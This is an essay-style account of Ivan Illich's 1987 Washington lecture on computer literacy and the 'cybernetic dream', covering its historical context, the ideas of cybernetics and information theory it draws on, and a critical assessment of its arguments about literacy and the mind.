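# Ivan Illich's 1987 Lecture "Computer Literacy and the Cybernetic Dream"

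## When and why Illich gave the lecture

"Computer Literacy and the Cybernetic Dream" is a short lecture that Ivan Illich, a historian and social critic, gave in Washington, DC, in February 1987. His listeners had come to discuss how schools should teach people about technology, but Illich talked about how people come to picture their own speaking, thinking and perceiving once they have taken the computer as their model. The lecture contains no technical exposition, though it relies on vocabulary from the mathematics and engineering of the 1930s and 1940s. Illich was also responding to a campaign that had swept through American schools in the previous few years.

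Illich (1926–2002) came from Vienna, the son of a Croatian father and a Sephardic Jewish mother. He studied crystallography in Florence, theology and philosophy in Rome and medieval history in Salzburg, became a Catholic priest, and spent much of his life in Mexico and the United States. At the end of the 1960s he withdrew from the service of the Church. He became known in the 1970s for attacking institutions that most of his readers considered plainly good, above all schools, in *Deschooling Society* (1971), and medicine, in *Medical Nemesis* (1975). In the 1980s he returned to studying the Middle Ages and became a historian of reading. In *Ivan Illich*, David Cayley (2021) recalls meeting him again in June 1987, four months after the Washington lecture, at a Toronto conference on orality and literacy. Illich was about to publish *ABC*, a book on the alphabet and the popular mind that he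 had written with Barry Sanders.

Illich had not always distrusted computers. One chapter of *Deschooling Society* proposed replacing schools with "learning webs", in which he thought computers could match people who wanted to learn something with others who wanted to teach it or learn it with them. The weblog post *breakdown of schools and cybernetics* (2011) notes that the chapter is full of "information", "networks" and "resources", language he later turned against. His tone had changed by March 1982. At a Tokyo symposium on "the computer-managed society", he compared what electronic devices were doing to speech with what fences had once done to common pasture. By the time he spoke in Washington, he had been thinking about computers, on and off, for more than fifteen years.

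Illich gave the lecture at the Second National Science, Technology and Society Conference on Technological Literacy, which ran from 6 to 8 February and was organised by a project at Pennsylvania State University. Science, technology and society (STS) was a movement to teach the three subjects together, so that pupils would learn how machines affect the world as well as how they work. It had made a slow start in schools. One of the first attempts, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Technically Speaking* (2002), was *Man-Made World*, a 1971 textbook series that few schools adopted. In *La alfabetidad informática y el sueño cibernético*, Jorge Echavarría Carvajal's Spanish translation of the lecture, Illich says that the audience consisted of educators, engineers and scientists, that technological literacy was on their agenda for the second year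 running, and that the theme this time was technology and imagination.

The gathering included critics as well as enthusiasts. The proceedings, *Technological Literacy* (Waks, 1987), contain 59 papers, and one of the headings is "challenges and critiques" of the STS movement itself. Another speaker, Richard Devon, gave a paper called "In Praise of Computer Illiteracy", in which he complained that the case for computers usually rested on prophecy and seldom on analysis of the present. Scepticism alone would not have shocked Illich's audience.

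Five years later Illich reprinted the lecture in *In the Mirror of the Past* (1992), a collection of his talks from 1978 to 1990. He placed it in the third part, beside *A Plea for Research on Lay Literacy*, an address he had given to educational researchers in San Francisco in August 1986. The Tokyo address is in the first part, among talks on peace, housing and economics. This placement suggests he saw the lecture as part of the history of literacy, with the computer as the latest episode.

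### Computer literacy in American schools

The phrase "computer literacy" in Illich's title was a slogan for the educational goal of teaching everyone to use computers, and sometimes to program them. American schools had taken up this goal quickly. *Computer Literacy Education* (Rosenberg, 1989), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reports that 53% of American schools had at least one computer for teaching in January 1983, and 86% did by the spring of 1985. Over the same two years, the number of computers in schools rose from 250,000 to a million, and the number of pupils using them rose from 4.5 million to 15 million. A federal survey in 1985 found that schools used their computers almost exclusively to teach about computers. It also found that the share of schools giving such instruction had risen since 1980 from 15% to 82% for elementary schools and from 50%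 to 93% for secondary schools.

Several groups pushed American schools to teach computing. *A Nation at Risk*, a national commission's 1983 warning about American education, listed computer science among five "new basics" for every high-school student. That year, 17 states had laws requiring or recommending computer-literacy teaching. When Senator Frank Lautenberg introduced a bill in 1984 to fund more of this teaching, he tied it to the country's position in the world economy. Parents and newspapers also pressed the schools, and manufacturers gave them computers or sold them at a discount, hoping to gain future customers.

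Advocates most often argued that everybody would need computer skills to get a job, that programming trained the mind in general, and that citizens who knew nothing about computers could not take part in public decisions. They were less clear about what pupils should know. In 1983, a panel of experts convened by a federal statistics office defined computer literacy as whatever knowledge and skill with computers people need to get by in a society based on information. This definition left open what pupils should learn. Rosenberg observes that nobody had spoken of telephone literacy or radio literacy in this way. The word "literacy" put the computer on a level with print and classed people without computer skills as illiterate. An officer of the National Council of Teachers of English called this use of the word "raw propaganda".

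Rosenberg wanted to know whether the courses supported the claims. For the thesis, Rosenberg read some 250 publications, including about three dozen textbooks and curriculum guides, and observed two courses in Massachusetts, one for eighth-graders and one for teachers and administrators. Rosenberg also interviewed eleven teachers and computer coordinators, surveyed the educators enrolled in the second course, and sent a questionnaire to computer professionals over an international network. These professionals had had little part in the debate, although they were the people most likely to be computer literate.

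Classroom teaching was very different from what the speeches described. Pupils memorised the names of components and learned to handle floppy disks. A New York City guide asked them to state at least one use of the computer in the home. The teachers' course defined an operating system, which manages a computer's hardware and other programs, as something that "directs the flow of electricity", and two dozen teachers left to teach this to others. Rosenberg judged much of the instruction to be preparation for menial clerical work. The professionals scorned the emphasis on mechanical skills.

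Some courses also explicitly aimed to give pupils "positive attitudes about computers". In one class the children began by worrying about the harm that large computer systems might do, and ended by reassuring each other that experts somewhere understood and controlled them. Rosenberg calls this comforting but wrong, since many such systems had grown too large for any person or small group to understand. Rosenberg comes close here to describing computer literacy as an ideology that taught pupils to adjust to automation and leave decisions about the machines to others, while their textbooks told them that they were now in control.

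Two courses in one state are limited evidence about a whole country, and Rosenberg did not test pupils before and after, so the thesis does not show what they learned. The professionals who answered were volunteers. Rosenberg particularly thanks readers of an electronic forum on the risks of computing, who were probably less content with their field than most of their colleagues. The strongest evidence comes from the curriculum guides and textbooks, which were used well beyond Massachusetts and which Rosenberg found strikingly alike.

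Rosenberg concluded that schools should either drop such courses or improve them by spending less time on keyboards and more on what computers can and cannot do. Illich also thought little of the keyboard skills, which he called a kind of pseudo-literacy. But he was worried about the picture of mind and language that comes with the machine, and a better syllabus would not have resolved that worry, because a good course might pass the picture on more effectively than a bad one. Understanding this picture requires a few ideas that Illich took for granted.

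### Feedback, the universal machine and the bit

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines through messages and feedback. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in the 1940s, from the Greek word for a steersman. Feedback means that a system uses the results of its own action to correct that action. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the set temperature, and turns the furnace on or off; the room warms or cools, and the thermostat measures again. Wiener described living bodies in the same terms, treating messages carried by nerves like messages carried by wires. When a person picks up a pencil, signals from the eyes and muscles indicate how far the hand still has to go, and the nervous system keeps reducing the gap. In some patients with an injured cerebellum, this correction goes wrong, and the hand overshoots and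 swings from side to side, much as a badly adjusted steering engine does.

The universal machine is older, and at first it existed only on paper. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1936 (Illich's lecture dates it to the "fatal" year of 1932–33, which may be a slip, or may owe something to Hitler's coming to power that winter). Turing imagined a device that moves along a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The device is always in one of a finite number of states, and a fixed table determines what it does next. For example, a line of the table might specify that in state 3, on reading a 1, the device writes a 0, moves one square to the left and goes into state 5. The table never refers to what the symbols stand for. Machines with different tables do different jobs. Turing then showed that the table of any such machine can be written out as a string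 of symbols, and that a single machine, the universal one, can read that string from its tape and carry out every step the other machine would have taken. This is why one computer can both keep accounts and play chess.

The third idea is information, as defined in 1948 by Claude Shannon, an engineer and mathematician at Bell Laboratories. To work out how much a telephone or telegraph line can carry, Shannon measured a message by the number of alternatives it rules out. If a sender picks one of *N* equally likely messages, the choice carries log₂ *N* bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

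Suppose a relief office and its field station have agreed on eight equally likely messages, including "famine" and "33". Three yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, so the office can send each message as three binary digits, such as 101 for "famine" and 010 for "33". Each message carries three bits. If the office swapped the two codes, the engineer who maintains the line would not have to change anything.

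When the messages are not equally likely, one with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a rare message carries more than a common one. If "33" comes up half the time and the other seven messages share the rest equally, "33" carries one bit and "famine", with a probability of 1 in 14, carries about 3.8. "Famine" carries more because it is rarer, not because famine is serious. If the station reported famine almost every day, the word would carry almost no information.

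In this theory, noise is any disturbance that alters a signal in transit. If static on the line turns 101 into 100, the office reads a different message from the one the station sent. The remedy is redundancy, which is whatever part of a signal goes beyond the minimum. If the station sends every digit three times, "famine" goes out as 111000111, and the office can correct a single wrong digit by taking the majority in its group of three. The signal then uses nine digits to carry three bits, so two-thirds of it is redundant. Ordinary language has a great deal of redundancy, which is why a reader can easily correct "famne".

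Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his theory, and said so. The engineer's problem is to reproduce at one end of the line the message chosen at the other, whatever the message is about. Shannon did not claim that messages have no meaning, or that people talking to each other are doing what a telegraph does, but a person can go on to assume these things without noticing. In Illich's lecture, a schoolteacher feels something when she speaks of hopeless famine and nothing when she says "33". One of her pupils treats words as units of information and monitors the noise and redundancy.

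Illich approached the conference's theme by asking how to stay awake in the age of computers. He told his audience that imagination works day and night, and that he would speak about the daytime imagination of people who sit under the neon lights of their offices. The machine and its logic concerned him only insofar as they cause a state of mind that vaguely resembles dreaming. He would address skill with keyboards and switches only indirectly, and he thought it useful mainly for keeping one's sense of humour in a programmed world.

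## How the alphabet and the computer serve as models of the mind

Illich began his argument in Washington by distinguishing three ways that tools affect human life. First, tools are means that an engineer chooses, improves and applies to a job. Second, they change how people deal with one another. Illich says the telephone created a new attitude, still called "trust", towards people one talks to but cannot see. Third, a tool can become a metaphor that shapes thought. His examples are the clock, the engine, the page covered with letters, and what he calls a rosary of binary digits. Somebody who has never repaired a clock can still feel "wound up" or "run down". A tool becomes a culture's ruling metaphor when the whole culture uses it, mostly without noticing, as its model of mind, speech and self.

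Illich postponed discussing the engineer's use of the computer and its social effects. His reason is clearer in the address he had given in San Francisco six months earlier. As Illich argues in *Un alegato en favor de la investigación sobre el alfabetismo laico* (1989), the Spanish version of *A Plea for Research on Lay Literacy*, the cybernetic mentality has nothing to do with anyone's skill at operating a computer. If so, watching people use computers will reveal little about it. In a radio interview that Cayley broadcast in *Conversations with Ivan Illich* in 1989, Illich said he hoped to turn a few people's attention from what tools are useful for to how they affect perception. He did not keep these subjects as separate as he suggests, since in San Francisco he also asked whether schools had become places of initiation into the cybernetic mentality, which is a question about social institutions.

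Illich also limited his discussion to the Western mind, which he regarded as the product of thousands of years of the alphabet and alphabetic text. He would not discuss how the computer as metaphor affects Japanese children, who study ideograms for three hours almost every day for eleven years. He explained that history was essentially what he knew, that he was studying how alphabetic writing had given Europeans assumptions they never questioned, and that he wanted to treat the computer metaphor as a subject for history and literature rather than sociology. He therefore did not have to say how many people think in the new way, but the lecture also contains no evidence about this.

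Within these limits, the argument has four premises:

1. Alphabetic text has been the West's ruling metaphor.
2. Classical science grew from people who recorded the sounds of the words in which they discussed nature, so it is a product of the alphabetic mind.
3. Turing's universal machine is a "singularity" inside the mental space of that mind, a place where its ordinary rules break down, as the rules of space and time do in a black hole.
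4. Wiener's cybernetic metaphor is now reshaping that space, and with it the way people perceive.

The lecture asserts most of this in a few sentences. Illich had set out the support for it in San Francisco.

### Lay literacy

Illich distinguishes clerical literacy, the ability to read and write, from lay literacy, the assumptions about words, memory and self that readers and non-readers share in a society shaped by writing. He names the first after the medieval clergy who had it. People with lay literacy assume that writing can freeze speech, that the mind stores and retrieves memories, that the conscience holds secrets one can examine, and that words can describe experience. (The Spanish translation has "cannot" in these clauses, but the rest of the address makes sense only without the negation.) Illich compares such assumptions to the axioms of geometry. He says Euclid treated a statement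 about parallel lines as self-evident, and Western scholars took two thousand years to see that it held for only one kind of space. For Illich, the alphabetic mind is likewise a mental space, and the people inside it do not recognise its axioms as axioms.

Illich got the idea that writing changes thought from students of epic poetry. Milman Parry, an American classicist, showed in the 1920s that Homer's stock phrases, such as "swift-footed Achilles", fit particular stretches of the verse. A singer could compose aloud from a supply of them without hunting for the exact word. Illich takes from Parry the view that oral and written composition differ so sharply that people raised on writing can hardly recover the singer's experience. He says that in an oral culture a syllable or a whole sentence may fall between two silences, but not a "word" of the kind found in a dictionary.

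Walter Ong, a Jesuit literary scholar, drew on the work of Parry and others to form a general thesis that "writing restructures consciousness", a phrase of his quoted in The Frailest Thing's *For Your Consideration*. Illich needs this claim about minds, which is broader than Parry's discovery about how verse was made.

Illich extends this argument to people who could not read. Most of his examples come from the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when, he says, the number of documents used to transfer land in England grew at least a hundredfold. Before then, a father put a clod of earth into the hands of the son who was to inherit, and a seller walked the land with the buyer. Now a notary described the plot on parchment, and even serfs carried seals. Peasants saw the Last Judgement carved over the church door, with an angel holding the Book of Life open at the page of a single soul. In 1215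 the Fourth Lateran Council made confession a duty for every Christian, so people who could not read learned to examine their consciences as if consulting a record.

Illich told Cayley that all this happened without any rise in the share of people who could write. He explained how someone who could not write might come to think this way: "I know that some people can write and that's how they do it."

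The land documents are good evidence, since a peasant who dictates to a notary is doing something new. The carvings and the rules for confession are weaker evidence because clergy designed them. They show what the clergy wanted peasants to believe about themselves, which may not be what the peasants believed.

Other technologies have also served as models of the self. In *Turing's Man* (1984), J. David Bolter, a classicist who had also trained in computer science, used the term "defining technology" for a device that supplies a culture with metaphors for nature and human beings. His examples include the spindle and the potter's wheel in ancient Greece, the clock in early modern Europe, and now the computer, which leads people to see themselves as processors of information. Illich agrees about the computer's effect, but Bolter treats it as the latest in a series of such technologies, while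 Illich describes a single metaphor, text, that lasts for millennia and then fails. Illich also lists the clock and the engine as metaphors, and he does not explain in the lecture why the page ranks above them. He could argue that the philosophers who compared the body to a clock did so in books, within a mental space that text had already created. That is plausible, but calling text the "ruling" metaphor would then mean something like saying it was always in the background, which is harder to show.

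### Science and the sounds of words

Illich's premise about science is the weakest. He told the conference that the Chinese did not create classical science, and that for millennia they had expressed soundless abstractions in graphic form. The linguist John DeFrancis had already rejected this view of Chinese writing in *The Chinese Language* (1984). Most Chinese characters combine an element that hints at the meaning with one that hints at the pronunciation. The character for *mā*, "mother", combines the sign for "woman" with the sign for *mǎ*, "horse", which is there only for its sound. DeFrancis reports that such compounds make up 82% of the characters in a second-century dictionary and 97% in an eighteenth-century one, and estimates that the sound element helps the reader about two times in three.

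The scripts still differ, because an alphabet spells out consonants and vowels, while a Chinese character gives a rough clue to a whole syllable. In San Francisco, Illich made a narrower claim, that only the alphabet lets a person read a line aloud correctly without understanding any of it. Even that claim is too strong, because a syllabary, which has one sign for each syllable, also makes this possible.

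The narrower point doesn't support a conclusion about science either. Babylonian astronomers, who wrote in cuneiform, predicted eclipses. Ibn al-Haytham wrote an eleventh-century treatise on optics in Arabic, whose script normally omits the short vowels and so doesn't count as an alphabet under Illich's distinction between the alphabet and Semitic writing. Europeans had used the alphabet for some two thousand years before Galileo. It may have been one condition of modern science among many. Illich could have dropped the comparison with China with little loss to his argument, since he had just said that he would keep to the West because it was what he knew.

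### Readers and non-readers among the Vai

If writing restructures consciousness, people who can write should think differently from their neighbours who cannot. This is hard to test because in most countries people learn to write at school, where they also learn much else. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), the psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole separated the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai of north-western Liberia. The Vai have their own syllabary, which one of them invented in the early nineteenth century. They learn it from relatives and friends rather than at school, and use it mainly for letters and records. Some also read the Qur'an in Arabic, and some learn English in government schools. About 28% of the men could read at least one of the three scripts, and about a fifth could read the Vai one.

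Scribner and Cole could therefore compare non-readers with people who had learned to read and write without going to school. They interviewed and tested more than six hundred adults, then ran smaller experiments. People sorted objects into groups, memorised lists and drew conclusions from stated premises. They also answered questions such as what they would call the thing in the night sky if everyone agreed to swap the names of the sun and the moon.

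Reading the Vai script did not generally improve abstraction, memory or logic. English schooling made a difference, mainly in how well people explained their answers. The other scripts had narrow effects that matched how people used them. Vai readers were better at understanding a sentence broken into separate syllables, which is roughly what reading their script requires. They were also better at explaining a board game to someone who could not see it, which resembles writing a letter. People who had memorized the Qur'an did better on a memory task in which the list grew by one item at a time.

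This is strong evidence against the idea that learning to write broadly transforms a person's mind. It bears less directly on the alphabet, because the Vai script is a syllabary and the only people in the study who used a full alphabet had also been to school.

Illich could have given a more radical reply. In San Francisco he discussed the fieldwork of Alexander Luria, a Soviet psychologist who found that people reasoned less from concrete situations as they learned to read and write. Illich did not dispute the change, but he called it quite false that the individual's ability to write causes the literate mind. If readers and non-readers in the same society share lay literacy, comparing them in the same towns will show little or no difference, which is more or less what Scribner and Cole found.

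This reply makes the theory hard to test by comparing individual readers. Even if the Vai readers had outscored their neighbours on every task, Illich could have attributed the result to clerical literacy and left his claims about lay literacy untouched. Comparing whole societies would be another test, and some of the ideas Illich attributes to the alphabet also appear where people had no alphabet. Egyptian paintings of the judgement of the dead show the god Thoth writing down the verdict. The Book of Daniel, in a Semitic script without full vowels, describes a heavenly court opening its books more than a thousand years before the carvings over European church doors. In Chinese popular religion, officials of the underworld keep registers of what each person has done. It seems that any society with scribes and officials can come to picture a life as a written account. This supports Illich's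 view that writing gives people a model of the self, but counts against the special role he gives to the alphabet.

Historians could also look at what medieval non-readers said, for example in testimony recorded by courts and inquisitors. If villagers went on talking about memory and conscience without images drawn from writing, lay literacy would seem to have been largely confined to the clergy. Illich partly admits that the question is open. At the end of the San Francisco address, he calls for research into how far the literate and the illiterate share this mentality, although he has assumed for much of the address that they do.

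### Turing's machine as a break

Echavarría's Spanish translation of the lecture dates Turing's machine to 1932–33 instead of 1936. The mistake may not be Illich's, since the translation also turns Milman Parry into "Wilman" and the physicist Fritjof Capra into "Frank". But Illich was imprecise with dates. His San Francisco address, also in translation, places Bernhard Riemann's work on geometry at the beginning of the twentieth century, although Riemann had lectured on it in 1854. The argument doesn't depend on the year. In San Francisco, Illich placed the break somewhere in the second quarter of the twentieth century, which covers both dates for Turing's machine.

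A better question is whether there was a break at all between the alphabetic and the cybernetic mental spaces. Illich calls them heteronomous, meaning that each follows its own laws and concepts from one do not carry over into the other. Others see continuity. Kuhns, in *A dictionary of Marshall McLuhan’s quotations*, records a 1972 remark in which McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, derived yes-or-no programming entirely from the alphabetic habits of the West. More recently, Lassègue and Longo, in *L’alphabet de l’esprit. Critique de la raison numérique*, set out to explain the digital through the relations between writing, calculation and the machine. Turing's own paper supports this view, since he justifies his machine by analysing what a person does when calculating with symbols on paper ruled into squares like a child's arithmetic book.

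Illich can answer that letters stand for sounds that somebody once spoke, while binary digits can stand for anything, so a text has a speaker behind it and a string of bits need not. But his own history weakens this contrast. He says that the alphabet already allowed people to read without understanding, and that from the twelfth century the text became separate from any particular voice or manuscript. Since signs had been separating from speakers long before 1936, Turing's machine looks more like a late stage of that process than a break with it. In the later conversations of Illich and Cayley (2005), Illich makes a milder claim, treating the universal machine as an early germ of a change that came decades afterwards.

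The remaining premise is that the cybernetic metaphor is now changing how people think. In San Francisco, Illich said that holding the computer alone responsible for this change would be as wrong as crediting printing with the literate mind, which had formed centuries before Gutenberg. He found signs of the new mentality before computers were available as a model. In 1945, for instance, the telegraph company Western Union advertised for messengers under a grand new title based on the word "communication". If the mentality can arrive before the computer and spread without it, then the number of computers in a country's schools doesn't measure how far the mentality has spread, and one has to look for it in the way people talk.

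Illich told Cayley that at a meeting in Chicago some twenty years earlier, a young social scientist had complained that Illich did not communicate with him. Illich replied that he had no intention of being a transmitter. He later repeated the story at a seminar in Freiburg, to fifteen or twenty men of about his own age and twenty or thirty students. None of the students understood what he meant, since they took it for granted that people transmit information to each other. About a quarter of the older men remembered how struck they had been when somebody first compared them to a computer or a system.

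A quarter of that group is four or five people, and they were talking to a man whose opinion was obvious. Still, the story fits a real change in vocabulary between two generations, though it does not show that the students perceived anything differently. People say that the sun rises without believing that it moves round the earth, and a student may speak of getting a message across while paying close attention to the listener's face. To connect vocabulary with perception, Illich told his Washington audience about a teacher and one of her pupils.

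## What Illich means by the cybernetic dream

The teacher, the pupil and the phrase "cybernetic dream" come from Morris Berman, an American cultural historian who published an article on the subject in the *Journal of Humanistic Psychology* in 1986. *El sueño cibernético del siglo XXI*, the Spanish version of the article, describes the dream as the belief that people can do without what they learn from their bodies, their sleep and their dealings with plants and animals. A person who believes this regards reality as programming or pattern, and expects a final technical fix to neutralise the pain and conflict of human life. Illich uses the phrase for the state of mind that goes with the belief, which is disembodied, or cut off from the feeling, sensing body of the person who speaks or perceives.

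### Berman's three levels

Berman found the dream at three levels of American life. The highest was philosophy, where several popular authors offered "holistic" replacements for mechanistic science, which explains a thing by breaking it into parts. The physicist David Bohm described reality as a continual folding and unfolding. The biologist Rupert Sheldrake proposed "morphogenetic fields", through which living things supposedly take on the forms and habits of earlier ones. Douglas Hofstadter, a computer scientist, treated the self as a pattern of symbols in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979).

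Berman thinks these authors were completing three centuries of mechanistic science, with the computer in place of Descartes's clock, though they believed they were breaking with it. His main reason is that their theories are pure form and fit any content. People had used Sheldrake's fields to explain the growth of the movement against nuclear weapons, for example, but the fields could equally explain the spread of the weapons or the rise of fascism. Such a theory can no more account for values or anyone's experience than Newton's mechanics could.

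This complaint is fair against a theory offered as a whole view of the world, but not against formal theories in general, since we can use arithmetic equally well to count loaves or bombs. Berman more or less grants this when he says he has nothing against computers as tools and is glad to have them for eye operations and flight schedules.

At the second level, the professions, Berman describes people recasting their subjects in the language of information. Some of his examples are shaky. He traces the word "ecosystem" to systems theory, but the British botanist Arthur Tansley introduced it in 1935, more than a decade before Wiener's book on cybernetics. The examples from therapy are better. In *Psycho-Cybernetics*, a self-help book of the 1960s, Maxwell Maltz called the unconscious a goal-seeking "servomechanism", an engineering term for a device that steers itself by feedback. Eugene Nichols's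 *The Science of Mental Cybernetics* (1971) came with 23 "mental action" cards that imitated IBM punch cards. By the 1980s patients spoke of erasing their old tapes, reprogramming themselves, and stopping other people from pushing their buttons.

Berman's most detailed example is neuro-linguistic programming. Its founders, Richard Bandler and John Grinder, watched three celebrated therapists, broke what they did into bits of information, and reassembled the bits into a model that they said anyone could learn. Berman replies that one of the three, Fritz Perls, healed people through his physical presence, which no formula captures. He gives no evidence for this, but the founders' claim that anyone could copy Perls needed evidence just as much.

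The third level, which Berman considers the most important, was everyday life with home computers and video games. He describes teenagers crowded around a Pac-Man machine with glassy eyes, out of their bodies and away from their troubles, as if on a drug. He thinks home computers have a similar effect because they too give people a screen, images to operate on, and the impression that they can program reality.

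Berman admits that he knew of no exact studies of what these machines did to individuals and relied on general impressions. But the sociologist Sherry Turkle had already written about the relationships people form with computers in *Computer as Rorschach* (1980). Turkle described deeply subjective private worlds, different styles of programming, and people who used the machine to work through personal and political concerns. The title refers to the inkblot test, in which each person sees something different. Berman supposes that millions of users come away with the same picture of the world, but if Turkle is right, they need not.

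Berman also admits he can show no causal link between the three levels, but he says it would be naive to think them unconnected and assumes they belong to one social process. His own dates cast doubt on the idea that home computers are the base of that process, because the first three therapy books he cites had all appeared by 1975, before most people had seen a computer outside a film. This timing fits better with Illich's view, set out in San Francisco, that the cybernetic mentality can spread without the machine.

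Illich mentioned neither admission to his audience in Washington. He also made the article sound harsher than it is. Illich says the writers Berman examined were posing as disenchanted scientists, while Berman says that Bohm and Sheldrake deserve attention and respect. Illich also lists Jeremy Rifkin, a campaigner against genetic engineering, among the dreamers, but in the Spanish version of the article Rifkin is one of the critics. Berman cites Rifkin's warning in *Algeny* (1983) that biologists were starting to describe life as a flow of information, which Rifkin called the final desacralisation of nature. On this evidence, Illich put an ally of Berman's among Berman's opponents, though the Spanish version appears to be abridged and Berman may have criticised Rifkin elsewhere in the English text.

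Illich and Berman differ more over history. Berman sees the cybernetic dream as the last stage of the mechanical world-view. Illich repeats this, then adds that one could call the dream a "singularity", the word he had just used for Turing's machine. It is hard to see how the dream can both complete a tradition and suspend its rules. Illich needs a break in history because he wants to place the literate person and the cybernetic person on opposite sides of it.

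### Susan and Frank

Susan, a friend of Berman's, taught at a high school in northern Florida, and many of her pupils had computers at home. When she set an essay, they hurried back to their machines, typed in the key words, drew material from data banks and libraries, and edited the results. One day a boy called Frank stayed after class to show her his latest compilation. Susan said it was wonderful that he had collected so much, but asked him to put it aside, look at her, and tell her in his own words what he felt about the problem. Frank looked puzzled and said he didn't understand what she was asking. Susan told Berman that if she could afford it, she would retire to Key West and go diving for the rest of her life.

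Illich said the story had impressed him so much that he would simply elaborate on it. Berman's Spanish text gives no subject for Frank's essay. In Illich's telling, the essay is about drought and famine south of the Sahara, which turns a boy baffled by a question about his feelings into one who can write about starving people and feel nothing. Illich may have heard about the subject from Berman, but he may equally have supplied it himself.

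He then turns the two people into types. He calls Susan an "ideal type", the sociologist Max Weber's term for a deliberately simplified figure that helps a scholar compare real cases. For this Susan, every statement comes from somebody who stands by it. She cannot mean something without feeling it, and the words of a sentence are like the planks of a bridge to another person's feelings. An example that Berman borrows from the philosopher John Searle helps explain this. One can make a computer print "I am thirsty", but nobody in their right mind would bring it a glass of water, because although the sentence is well formed, no thirsty person is saying it.

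Susan's mind, however, is shaped by writing. Illich says that she speaks in words that people have written down, and that thinking is for her a silent kind of spelling. She has also worked hard at her balance. In Illich's English, as quoted in The Frailest Thing, she has trained "her inner Descartes and her inner Pascal to watch each other". Descartes stands here for the reasoning mind and Pascal for the heart, which he said has reasons of its own. Berman traces the trouble to Descartes's clockwork universe, but Illich gives Descartes a permanent place in the healthy person's mind. He wants people to go on reading well, whereas Berman wants knowledge to return to dreams, the senses and a kind of magic.

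Illich's Frank treats words as units of information, which he assembles into messages. He wants them to be consistent and precise. He suppresses his feelings to stay calm, because they might bring on anxiety or terror. He thinks of his eyes and ears as sensors. Illich pictures him gliding over the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and recording the parched ground, the dying camels and the growing despair of the people below. His mind is a camera that doesn't distort the signals, and he wants Susan to grade the shots he has arranged as a "text".

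The story is very weak evidence about computers. It reached Illich at third hand, from Susan through Berman, and nobody asked Frank what he had meant. Teachers normally tell pupils to keep their feelings out of an essay, so a boy who had done what the assignment required might well wonder what his teacher now wanted. He may also have been shy. Children copied essays out of encyclopaedias long before they had data banks, and one of them might have given Susan the same blank look. To show that the computer was to blame, one would have to compare Frank with classmates who had used library books, or with himself before his parents bought the machine.

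Berman thought that pupils like Frank might be typical within ten years, and that everyone might have a cybernetic consciousness within thirty. Those thirty years ended around 2016, and it is still easy to find people who think Frank's answer is sad.

Illich's description of Frank has a further problem. Shannon deliberately left meaning out of information theory, so an engineer who uses it to design a telephone line makes no claim about how people understand each other, and Illich would have no quarrel with that engineer. His target has to be the person who extends the theory to conversation. The therapy books show that such people existed. Berman insists that they were applying cybernetics correctly, because self-correcting feedback is the basis of the subject and the theory can be extended to human relations without contradicting it. But the fact that a theory can be applied to human relations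 is no reason to think that it captures what matters about them. A married couple, for example, would learn very little about their marriage from the fact that they and a thermostat may both correct themselves by feedback.

Frank does not behave as Shannon's theory would suggest, because he cares whether his words are accurate, and accuracy depends on meaning. A report that rain has failed in Mali is accurate only if "rain", "failed" and "Mali" refer to something. Illich confuses information in Shannon's sense, which has nothing to do with facts, with information in the everyday sense, which consists of them. The Frank he describes resembles a careful reporter, and a reporter's detachment can be useful. Someone working out how much grain a district needs, and by when, may do better if he sets his feelings aside for a while. Illich's worry makes most sense if Frank can no longer recover those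 feelings afterwards.

Illich had an answer to part of this criticism, since he was offering history and literature rather than sociology. As literary types, Susan and Frank don't need empirical evidence to show what it would be like to live entirely by one picture of language or the other, whether or not anyone does. But Illich also told the conference that he knew many Susans who had turned hostility to computers into an ideology, and many Franks who had become zombies. A literary type can't support these claims about actual people.

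### A sleep without waking

Illich quotes the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, as Berman had done, to describe the danger Frank is in. The passage comes from "Eye and Mind", an essay about painting that Merleau-Ponty published in January 1961, a few months before his death. It opens with a complaint about "operational" thinking, the habit of treating things only as material for experiments and models, so that thinking about something just means testing and transforming it. Scientists who succeed with a model in one field then try it everywhere. Merleau-Ponty attributes this attitude to a fashionable philosophy of science, not to science itself.

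Illich took the ideology of cybernetics as his example because its reasoning seemed circular to him. People build machines that process signals, then use those machines as a model for describing nature as the same kind of process. They then explain human creations, presumably including the machines, as products of that natural process. No step in this reasoning draws on what people know of themselves from their own lives.

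Merleau-Ponty then says that if this way of thinking were extended to human beings and their history, a person would really become the *manipulandum*, the thing to be handled, that he takes himself to be. The culture would enter "a sleep, or a nightmare, from which there is no awakening". An ordinary dream ends when something outside it, such as an alarm clock, wakes the sleeper. But if people came to act as the model describes them, they would have nothing left to check it against, and it would seem true everywhere.

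Berman quotes the words about the nightmare, and in his last sentence he softens the nightmare to a dream from which there will be no easy awakening. Illich leaves the words out, but they are the most likely source of his opening theme of staying awake. The passage also explains why Illich speaks of dreaming even though Frank is alert at his keyboard, since Frank can be awake and still have nothing outside the model to wake up to.

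Merleau-Ponty's way of waking from the dream was to return to the body and to the world as people see and touch it. Illich adopts this idea but divides it between two characters. Susan has the living body, present in each word and gesture, while Frank's body is the faceless "information machine". In Merleau-Ponty's essay, these are two ways of regarding one body. He says that people may legitimately think of a possible body as an information machine, provided they don't mistake it for the actual body that each of them calls "mine". Frank has an actual body too, so the essay supports a warning about how people describe themselves more than the idea that they come in two kinds.

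A few pages later, at least in the English translation, Merleau-Ponty calls the eyes "computers of the world". He is arguing that eyes are much more than receptors for light, and nobody would say he was caught up in the cybernetic dream. Evidently, a writer can use the computer metaphor without being caught up in that dream.

### Face and interface

Illich noticed that he had described Susan and Frank as standing opposite each other but had avoided saying they faced each other. He was even less willing to say this of a person and a screen. In the English text quoted by The Frailest Thing, he thinks of the glazed look that a screen brings to its user's eyes and says, "my entrails rebel when somebody says that screen and eye are 'facing' each other". The glazed look probably also comes from Berman and the Pac-Man players.

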